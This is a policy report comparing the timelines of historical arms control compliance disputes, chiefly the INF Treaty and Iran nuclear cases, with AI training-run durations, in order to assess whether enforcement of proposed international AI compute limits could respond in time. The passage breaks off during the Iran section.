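# Arms control compliance disputes and the speed of AI development: can enforcement act in time?

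## What it means for enforcement to come in time

Arms control agreements limit what states may build, test or deploy, and they depend on the parties' ability to notice a breach and respond. A compliance dispute runs from the first suspicion that a party is breaking an agreement to a response or settlement, and tends to last years. In July 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, about five years after the accusation.

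A training run, the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model, lasts weeks or months. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit such runs. If a government broke one of these agreements and the other parties took five years to respond, its developers would by then have finished the forbidden model, copied it and built several successors. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, so this report compares actual arms control cases with measured AI development times, modeling and proposals.

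### The stages of enforcement and the timeliness test

Six things have to happen between the start of a violation and a response that works.

1. Detection: another party obtains the first credible evidence.
2. Assessment: analysts work out what the evidence means, and officials become confident enough to act on it.
3. Accusation: a government puts the charge to the violator, in private or in public.
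4. Dispute: the accused party denies the charge, explains it away, makes counter-charges or bargains over access.
5. Decision: the other parties choose a response.
6. Effect: the response starts to hurt or stop the violator. Money runs short, chips no longer arrive, or the power goes off.

The time that detection takes, counted from the start of the violation, is the detection lag. The time from the first credible evidence to a measure that actually takes effect is the response time, and it covers everything from assessment onward. Against these two stands the response window, the time available to act before the violation achieves its purpose or becomes irreversible. If the window is also counted from the start of the violation, the test is a short inequality:

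detection lag + response time < response window

The stages of enforcement can overlap, so what matters is the total elapsed time, which may be shorter than the simple sum. Governments can assess new evidence while a dispute is under way, and an agreement can fix the response beforehand so that little remains to decide. Detection can even come before the violation, because a state that needs a new data centre for a forbidden training run has to build it first, and construction is visible. No one knows the durations in advance, so the parties to an agreement can only judge how likely the inequality is to hold and whether that likelihood is good enough.

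If the response alone takes longer than the window, no improvement in detection can help. In the following example, a violator needs 100 days from the start of a forbidden training run to reach the point where nobody can recall the model. All figures in the example are invented and are in days.

| Stage | Slow sensor, slow decision | Fast sensor, slow decision | Slow sensor, fast decision | Fast sensor, fast decision |
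|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Assessment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accusation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dispute | 120 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 280 | 241 | 115 | 76 |

A sensor that raises the alarm after one day saves 39 days, however long the dispute and decision take. If both are slow, the response still arrives 141 days late, and the violator loses nothing from the earlier alarm. Once the parties have cut the dispute and decision to 15 days, saving those 39 days lets a response that would have been slightly late arrive in time.

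Sanctions imposed late can still punish a violator, and the expectation of punishment may deter the next one. But they do not take back what the violator gained, and American officials set a stricter standard on that point.

### The standard of effective verification

In 1988, when the US Senate was considering the INF Treaty, the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective verification" for senators. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect it early enough to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Secretary of State James Baker kept this definition in 1992 for the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even where these posed no immediate risk.

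The definition did not require perfect detection. A few hidden missiles mattered little to a country with thousands of warheads, so a violator would have had to cheat on a large scale, and for a long time, to gain anything. That gave the other side ample time to respond. The definition also focused mainly on intelligence and inspection. It assumed that a government with the evidence would assess it, choose a response and carry it out in the time that remained.

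How much certainty is enough has always been a political question as well as a technical one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

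Daley then applies the question of timing to AI, using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The parties would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. That last provision addresses the dispute and decision stages, where better sensors have no effect.

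Daley also gives a reason the nuclear standard may not carry over to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, so neither side could gain much from a small violation. If a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. A single successful violation could then be significant, with no long build-up during which the other side might catch it. Whether AI leads last is unsettled, and Daley treats the shared interest in early warning as an assumption.

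### Why proposals centre on computing power

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Even very large models fit on a few storage drives, so a finished model is far easier to move out of a building than a missile.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run is a rough guide to how much went into the model. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The two units together give the length of a run:

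duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × FLOP per second that each one achieves)

An H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000, so others have less time to respond when a violator has more chips.

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, usually called compute. Nearly all detailed proposals for AI agreements try to control compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is the easiest of the three to control verifiably because it is physical. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and hide. Chips have a physical location, draw power and give off heat, and specialised AI chips do the work so much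 better than other hardware that a serious developer can hardly avoid them.

The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Because new chips come from so few places, inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre.

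Compute also gives a rough definition of a significant violation. Many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount above which a breach becomes possible, in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before it begins, so an agreement can require them to declare it in advance. But better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation, so a threshold that catches every dangerous run today may miss some later. As the compute required shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail well before the monitoring of declared sites does.

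Koopmanschap and Barten's survey compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include satellite surveillance, and six include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspected site at short notice. Four include kill-switches, which disable the chips themselves. Most of these measures would speed up detection and assessment, while a kill-switch would make a response take effect faster once somebody had decided to use it. The survey deliberately leaves out the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violators. It examines whether the measures could work, and doesn't estimate how long accusation, dispute and decision would take under any of the proposals.

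Much of what enforcement would need also hasn't been built. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Agreements to detect and respond to computational emergencies come closest to the fast enforcement at issue here. They rated these unverifiable at the time and only "maybe" verifiable after the same five years.

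### AI agreements and proposals in December 2026

No agreement now in force lets one state inspect another's AI development or penalise it for a forbidden training run. Existing arrangements between governments mostly provide for talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November (Xinhua, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could shorten the accusation stage from weeks to hours, but it produces no evidence and commits neither side to any response.

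The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns the use of AI and does not limit training. A market-news item, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this is weak evidence of a commitment that anyone could enforce. At the same gathering, however, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

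In the United States, the main instrument is a promise by companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation, with four layers of controls and auditing that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Evaluators might well notice a broken promise early, but if the obligation is only moral, it is unclear what would happen to the company next.

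The more specific ideas come from the laboratories' own leaders. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance Amodei warns would be hard to verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for American legislation, including audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors. It rejects a full stop to development as infeasible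 and undesirable.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Each threshold would bind until that demonstration, so Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, is too quick to dismiss the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a threshold binds only if someone other than the developer can tell when a model has reached it.

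OpenAI suggests using pretraining loss as the yardstick. Often expressed as perplexity, it measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November and proposed that laboratories each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that a complete regime would need to mitigate the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a laboratory could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable in that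 stage.

Enforcement is also difficult because a model's training loss appears only on the developer's own computers, whereas satellites can see a data centre and a registry can count its chips. Another laboratory or government would learn that a limit had been passed only when the developer or someone with inside access, such as Amodei's embedded evaluators, reported it.

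## The INF Treaty dispute, from first tests in 2008 to withdrawal in 2019

The INF Treaty banned possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. On-site inspections ended on 31 May 2001, and after that each side relied mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence to detect violations by the other.

The dispute concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. According to the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2019), Russian Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart in October 2004 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and in February 2007 he raised a joint withdrawal, which Washington declined. Russia could have left alone on six months' notice, but it stayed and, on the US account, secretly developed the missile, probably from the mid-2000s.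 The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* suggests that Russia may have stayed because it could delay an American response and still leave once the missile was ready, in which case it gained from prolonging the dispute.

### How the tests concealed the missile's range

The treaty did not restrict cruise missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let the parties test them on land. The test launcher had to be fixed, used only for testing, and distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, told reporters on 30 November 2018 how Russia had exploited this exception. His office published the statement as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

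Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, the kind that troops would use, but kept those flights under 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that had flown to a banned range and had also worked from a mobile launcher.

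To establish a violation, American analysts therefore had to show that the missile was the same in both series. The short flights did not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. That distance is hard to judge from outside, because a cruise missile can turn in flight and its range varies with altitude and route. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers a single flight unlikely to yield enough data for an estimate. Russia was also testing a permitted cruise missile, the 9M728, at the same test site, Kapustin Yar, and the two missiles look much alike.

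The test pattern made the evidence hard to collect and hard to publish. According to an analysis in The Diplomat, matching the two series of tests would presumably have required advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Publishing that evidence would have shown Russia what the United States could intercept.

### From the first tests to the public charge

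US officials have dated the start of flight testing to 2008. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave that year in the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018). Rose Gottemoeller, who held the same post under President Obama, told a House committee in 2015 that the United States knew of cruise missile tests in 2008. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said only that testing began in the late 2000s.

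The United States saw Russia test the missile before it could tell that the missile violated the treaty. Gottemoeller testified that Russia could well have been developing a new naval or air-launched missile, and that the United States learned only later in the test series that this one was ground-launched. In The Foreign Service Journal (2020), she wrote that this discovery came after 2010. The administration informed Congress of the evidence in late 2011, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Based on these dates, detection took about three years from the first test, and longer if the violation began with the secret development.

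American officials first raised the matter with Russia in May 2013, roughly eighteen months after telling Congress, and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. In early July 2014 the president's senior security officials agreed unanimously that the test was a "serious violation", and an official told Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in the assessment. The New York Times reported the finding on 28 July, and the State Department confirmed it the next day.

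In a one-sentence finding, the U.S. State Department (2014) determined that Russia was violating its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the forbidden range. The department named no missile and gave no evidence. An early news report, Exchange Monitor's *U.S. Formally Accuses Russia of Violating INF Treaty*, identified the weapon as the R-500, another name for the permitted 9M728, but American officials later said this was the wrong missile.

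US officials used the years before late 2011 to reach certainty, which the test pattern had made difficult. It is less clear what they gained by waiting another eighteen months. In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the Senate's debate on New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved that treaty in December 2010, so if Gottemoeller's dating is right, the firm suspicion came too late to affect the vote. Her account does not explain why officials who had already informed Congress waited until 2013 to confront Moscow. The Congressional Research Service thinks they may have wanted more information and more time to analyse it.

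### Talks, denials and deployment

Experts from the two countries met six times between September 2014 and January 2019, in four bilateral meetings and two sessions of the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had set up to resolve compliance questions. The first meeting took place in Moscow on 11 September 2014. *No Progress Made in INF Talks With Russia* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that the State Department said afterward that its concerns "were not assuaged" but that the exchange of views had been useful. The second meeting, in April 2015, also settled nothing.

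The experts then did not meet for almost nineteen months. Russia completed its flight-test programme by 2015. In June 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the Pentagon was still "developing and analyzing response options". By October 2016, American officials believed Russia was building more missiles than it could need for testing.

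Either party could convene the commission and the other had to attend, but the United States did not convene it until October 2016, more than two years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. The commission had not met for over a decade; the State Department dates the previous meeting to October 2003, the Congressional Research Service to 2000. It met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also present, and made no known progress. Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month. One unit stayed at Kapustin Yar and another moved to a base elsewhere in Russia. The second session, in December 2017, produced an agreed statement that the treaty was important. The commission did not meet in 2019, the year the treaty ended.

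Gottemoeller had argued in December 2015 that the talks were doing some good. Russia had not yet deployed the missile, she said, and it knew that the United States had exposed its programme. Russia deployed the missile a year later, but that doesn't refute her, since exposure may have slowed the deployment. However, the test programme had only just finished, and a year is a short time to move from testing to production and fielding, so Russia may simply have deployed the missile when it was ready.

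According to the U.S. State Department, Russian officials routinely denied wrongdoing, demanded more information to find out how the United States had detected the tests, and made accusations of their own. They also maintained that they did not know which missile the Americans meant. By 2017 the United States had given them the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's internal designation for the launcher's chassis.

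In late November 2017 American officials publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia almost immediately stopped denying that it existed, but denied that it could fly to a banned range. A year later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called it an upgraded missile for the Iskander system and said that a test at its maximum range, on 18 September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. The United States had waited more than three years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation to name the missile, presumably to protect its sources. In that time Russia finished testing the missile and began deploying it.

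### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations:

- **Target missiles.** To test its missile defences, the United States fired targets built with motors from retired ballistic missiles, and some of them flew about 1,000 kilometres. Washington replied that the treaty expressly allowed old booster stages for research and that these had never carried weapons.
- **Armed drones.** Some flew as far as a banned missile and, in Russia's view, met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington replied that a drone is a reusable aircraft that comes home.
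- **MK-41 launchers.** American warships use these launchers for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version on land in Romania, which became operational in May 2016, and planned another in Poland. Washington replied that the land version lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch Tomahawks.

The complaint about the launchers was the most serious. A timeline by NTI (2019), a group that works on nuclear risks, dates it to 28 July 2014, the day the American finding became public, so it appears to have been a response to that finding, though it pointed to a real ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition, which required that they launch a banned ground-based missile. But it found the definitions somewhat circular, and the treaty did not require the land version to look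 different from the naval one. Russia could not check the software from outside, just as the United States could not tell a missile's range from its casing.

At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. "To see the missile does not confirm the distance that missile can travel," Thompson said, according to a Guardian report cited by The Washington Times (2019).

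Russia held its display anyway, for foreign military attachés and journalists, on 23 January. Officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it held a bigger warhead and guidance system, and that it flew no farther. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. SIPRI considers it unclear whether the launcher or the container displayed held a 9M729 at all. The display was weak evidence of the missile's range. But the United States had also hardened its terms. In December, Thompson had told reporters that Russia could comply by changing the system so that it no longer exceeded the range limit. By mid-January, the United States would accept only the system's verified destruction.

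### From the response plan to withdrawal

On 8 December 2017 the Trump administration announced a three-part response. Diplomacy would continue, the Pentagon would begin research on an American ground-launched missile, and the Commerce Department would restrict exports to Novator and Titan, two Russian firms involved in the 9M729. The treaty allowed this research as long as the United States did not build or flight-test the missile. The administration wanted to show Russia what it stood to lose. Officials promised to end the military and economic measures if Russia complied, but it deployed more missiles.

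President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would "terminate" the treaty, citing Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) records that the announcement seemed to surprise NATO allies. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Two days later, Jon Huntsman, the U.S. ambassador to Russia, said he believed the United States had never before given Russia a deadline in this dispute.

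The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own participation the same day. A last round of talks in July achieved nothing, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The table gives the length of each stage. American officials have given only the year of the first test, so the figures in the fourth column start from mid-2008 and may be off by up to six months.

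| Step | Date | Since the previous step | Since the first test | Since the first private complaint | Since the first public charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight test | 2008 | – | – | – | – |
| Congress informed | Late 2011 | About 3½ years | 3½ years | – | – |
| First private complaint to Russia | May 2013 | About 1½ years | 5 years | – | – |
| NATO allies briefed | January 2014 | 8 months | 5½ years | 8 months | – |
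| Public charge | 29 July 2014 | 6 months | 6 years | 1 year 2 months | – |
| First commission session | 15 November 2016 | 2 years 4 months | 8½ years | 3 years 6 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Reported deployment | December 2016 | 1 month | 8½ years | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Response plan | 8 December 2017 | 1 year | 9½ years | 4 years 7 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Withdrawal announced | 20 October 2018 | 10 months | 10½ years | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 3 months |
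| 60-day notice | 4 December 2018 | 45 days | 10½ years | 5 years 7 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Suspension and notice of withdrawal | 2 February 2019 | 60 days | 10½ years | 5 years 9 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Exit | 2 August 2019 | 6 months | 11 years | 6 years 3 months | 5 years |

If the violation achieved its purpose when Russia deployed the missile, the response window was about eight and a half years. That is very long by the standards of AI development, but the United States still missed it. Even the export restrictions in the response plan, if they count as a measure that took effect, came a year after deployment. American officials first complained in private more than three and a half years before deployment, and they spent most of that time repeating the charge in meetings and annual reports.

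Russia's force grew in the later stages of the dispute. In March 2017, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the first deployment. By late 2018 Coats reported "multiple battalions", and the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* cites a US intelligence assessment, reported by The Wall Street Journal, of four battalions, one of them for testing. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, Russia did not remove any missiles in response to the sanctions, talks or deadlines.

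The dispute over the missile's range continued after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports a senior Ukrainian official's statement that Russia fired the 9M729 at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times since August 2025. A military source said that one fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters reviewed images of debris marked 9M729 from the village it hit, and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis found the parts consistent with the missile. If the distance is right, the missile flew more than twice as far as Russia had said it could. That figure came from Ukrainian rather than American sources, eleven years after the public charge.

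### Whether the United States waited too long

Critics in Congress thought the delay rewarded Russia. After the reports of October 2016, Representatives Mac Thornberry and Devin Nunes urged Obama to penalize Russia with economic sanctions and military measures. The chronology partly supports them, because the administration could have restricted exports to two companies and begun missile research allowed by the treaty more than two years before the deployment. Neither step required allied consent or any new evidence after July 2014.

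The officials who waited could defend the delay by Nitze's standard of effective verification, which depended on military significance. Defence Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, although he also thought it endangered allies and could erode other agreements. On that judgement, a few years' delay was tolerable. The officials also had a precedent for patience in the case of an illegal Soviet radar, which the United States detected in 1983. It publicly accused Moscow in January 1984, and the Soviet Union denied the charge for years before admitting the violation in 1989 and beginning to dismantle the radar in 1990.

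The stronger argument for waiting is that it gave the United States time to persuade its allies. Gottemoeller wrote in 2020 that the United States had been able to prove the violation to itself and its allies, and that all of them then joined in calling Russia out. The allies' position did change a great deal. At their September 2014 summit in Wales, NATO governments only called on Russia to ensure full and verifiable compliance. In December 2017 they affirmed that the United States was complying and urged Russia to address the concerns about its missile. By July 2018 they found a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". They did not state outright that the 9M729 violated the treaty until 4 December 2018, almost four years and eleven months after their first briefing.

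But the passage of time explains little of that last step, which came six weeks after Trump's announcement and four days after Coats explained the test pattern in public. The Diplomat reported that the United States had by then shared some of its intelligence with European governments. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) also describes a bargain in which allies led by Germany pressed Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance, and the foreign ministers agreed in return to declare Russia in material breach. The White House likewise attributed the 60-day period to consultations with Chancellor Angela Merkel and others. Those 60 days probably won more allied support than the two years after the public charge had. Earlier disclosure might have persuaded the allies sooner, but at a risk to intelligence sources that nobody outside the governments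 can gauge.

Allied support denied Russia the chance to blame the treaty's collapse on Washington alone, at least within NATO. The American case against Russia persuaded fewer governments outside the alliance. In December 2018, the United Nations General Assembly defeated a Russian resolution on the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The allies agreed that Russia had violated the treaty, but this did not settle how to respond. In June 2019, five weeks before the treaty ended, NATO's defence ministers were still listing measures they would consider, such as exercises, surveillance and missile defences, and they ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

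## The Iran nuclear file, from exposure in 2002 to sanctions in 2006

In the INF dispute, each side judged the other's compliance and chose its own response. The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had professional inspectors, a board of governments to rule on their findings, and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions binding on every member state. Even so, the first UN sanctions came on 23 December 2006, about four years and four months after the exposure of Iran's secret sites in August 2002.

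Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, requires it to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to let inspectors check those reports. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, so the legal case against Iran began with what it had failed to report.

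### The route from the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the director general, who "thereupon" passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the noncompliance "forthwith" and "shall" report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Under Article III.B.4, the agency also notifies the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence.

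The Statute sets no deadlines, though its wording suggests urgency. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lists the Board's formal finding as a separate step, after the director general passes on the report. The Board has no duty to report noncompliance until it makes that finding, and nothing obliges it to decide by a given date. A simple majority is enough, but the Board usually acts by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can delay the finding.

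The agency has few penalties of its own. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Only the Council can order sanctions, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them.

### From exposure to the November 2003 report

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a large underground facility at Natanz and a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors use. The following month the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president about the sites, and they agreed on a visit. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (6 June 2003), they planned it for October, but ElBaradei did not arrive until 21 February 2003. During that visit Iran declared two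 enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time.

Much of what the exiles had exposed was not clearly a violation. Under the arrangements then in force, Iran had to give the agency design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. In 1992 the Board had asked states to declare a plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran accepted this stricter rule only after the visit. Iran did not have to declare heavy water plants at all.

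The June report found violations elsewhere. Iran had imported natural uranium in 1991 without telling the agency, including 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Inspectors confirmed this only after repeatedly asking the country that had supplied the uranium. Iran had also processed some of the material at undeclared sites.

Iran controlled how quickly the inspectors could learn more. In February they asked to visit and take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran admitted it had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused at first, opened part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, and allowed sampling only in August. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imports. When inspectors found 1.9 kilograms of the imported gas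 missing, Iranian officials said that valves had leaked. In October they admitted they had used it to test centrifuges.

Meanwhile, enrichment went ahead. On 19 June the Board encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the pilot plant at Natanz. Six days later Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge there, and on 19 August it began testing ten machines connected in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas a little further.

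On 12 September the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to correct its failures. On 21 October the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the EU-3) obtained a promise in Tehran that Iran would suspend enrichment voluntarily. The suspension took effect on 10 November, 59 days after the Board's resolution. No later demand in the dispute produced a result so quickly, though the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that March, over suspected weapons programmes, may also have influenced Iran.

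On the same day, 10 November 2003, the IAEA reported that Iran had now admitted working on centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and secretly separating a small amount of plutonium. ElBaradei wrote that Iran's policy of concealment had continued until the previous month, and that there was no evidence to date of a link to a weapons programme. If the centrifuge work began around 1985, as these figures imply, the detection lag was about 17 years.

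### The European talks and the suspensions

The November report contained everything the Board would later need for a finding of noncompliance. The Board deplored the concealment in a resolution of 26 November, but it did not find Iran in noncompliance or report it to the Council. Two weeks earlier, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had told the BBC that "we should be reacting calmly", according to a collection of reactions by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. A report to the Council would have endangered the suspension that Straw and his two colleagues had just obtained.

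That suspension soon weakened. The two sides disagreed about which activities it covered, and in mid-2004 Iran resumed making centrifuge parts. The EU-3 then negotiated a broader suspension, and Iran notified the agency of it on 14 November 2004. Talks on a lasting settlement opened in December but made little progress, according to Security Council Report (2006), a research group that follows the Council's work.

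In the talks, the EU-3 demanded "objective guarantees" that Iran would not put its nuclear programme to military use and, according to Langenbach's issue brief on the case, urged it to give up enrichment eventually. Iran wanted recognition of a right to enrich, which it based on the NPT's Article IV on peaceful nuclear energy. Iran saw the suspension as a pause before resuming enrichment, while the Europeans hoped to make it permanent.

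In August 2005, under the newly elected president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran rejected the European offer and restarted its plant at Isfahan, which turns uranium concentrate into the gas used in centrifuges. The Board called for a return to full suspension on 11 August, but Iran ignored it. Iran reminded the agency that the suspension had been voluntary and not legally binding (Carnegie Endowment, 2006), and the Board's own resolutions had described it the same way. Iran's most alarming step in almost two years was therefore not a violation in itself, and the Board had to base its legal case on the older failures.

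### From the finding to the first sanctions

In a resolution of 24 September 2005, the IAEA's Board found that Iran's breaches detailed in the November 2003 report constituted noncompliance, more than 22 months after the agency had circulated that report. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. India's vote in favour surprised observers, who attributed it to the country's new relationship with the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*.

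Even then the Board did not report Iran to the Council. The resolution left the timing and content of that report for later, although under Article XII.C the Board "shall" make one. Straw (2005), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, stressed the importance of the size of the majority, and a demand for immediate referral would probably have reduced it. According to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), supporters deferred the report in September and again in November to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy.

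In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals at Natanz and resumed centrifuge research. On 4 February the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the UN Security Council. ElBaradei sent the file to New York the same day, and the UN secretary-general passed it to the Council on 6 February. Transmitting the report took two days, after a political delay of more than four months. Meanwhile, Russia and Iran were discussing a plan to enrich uranium for Iran in Russia. Both claimed progress shortly before the vote, according to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

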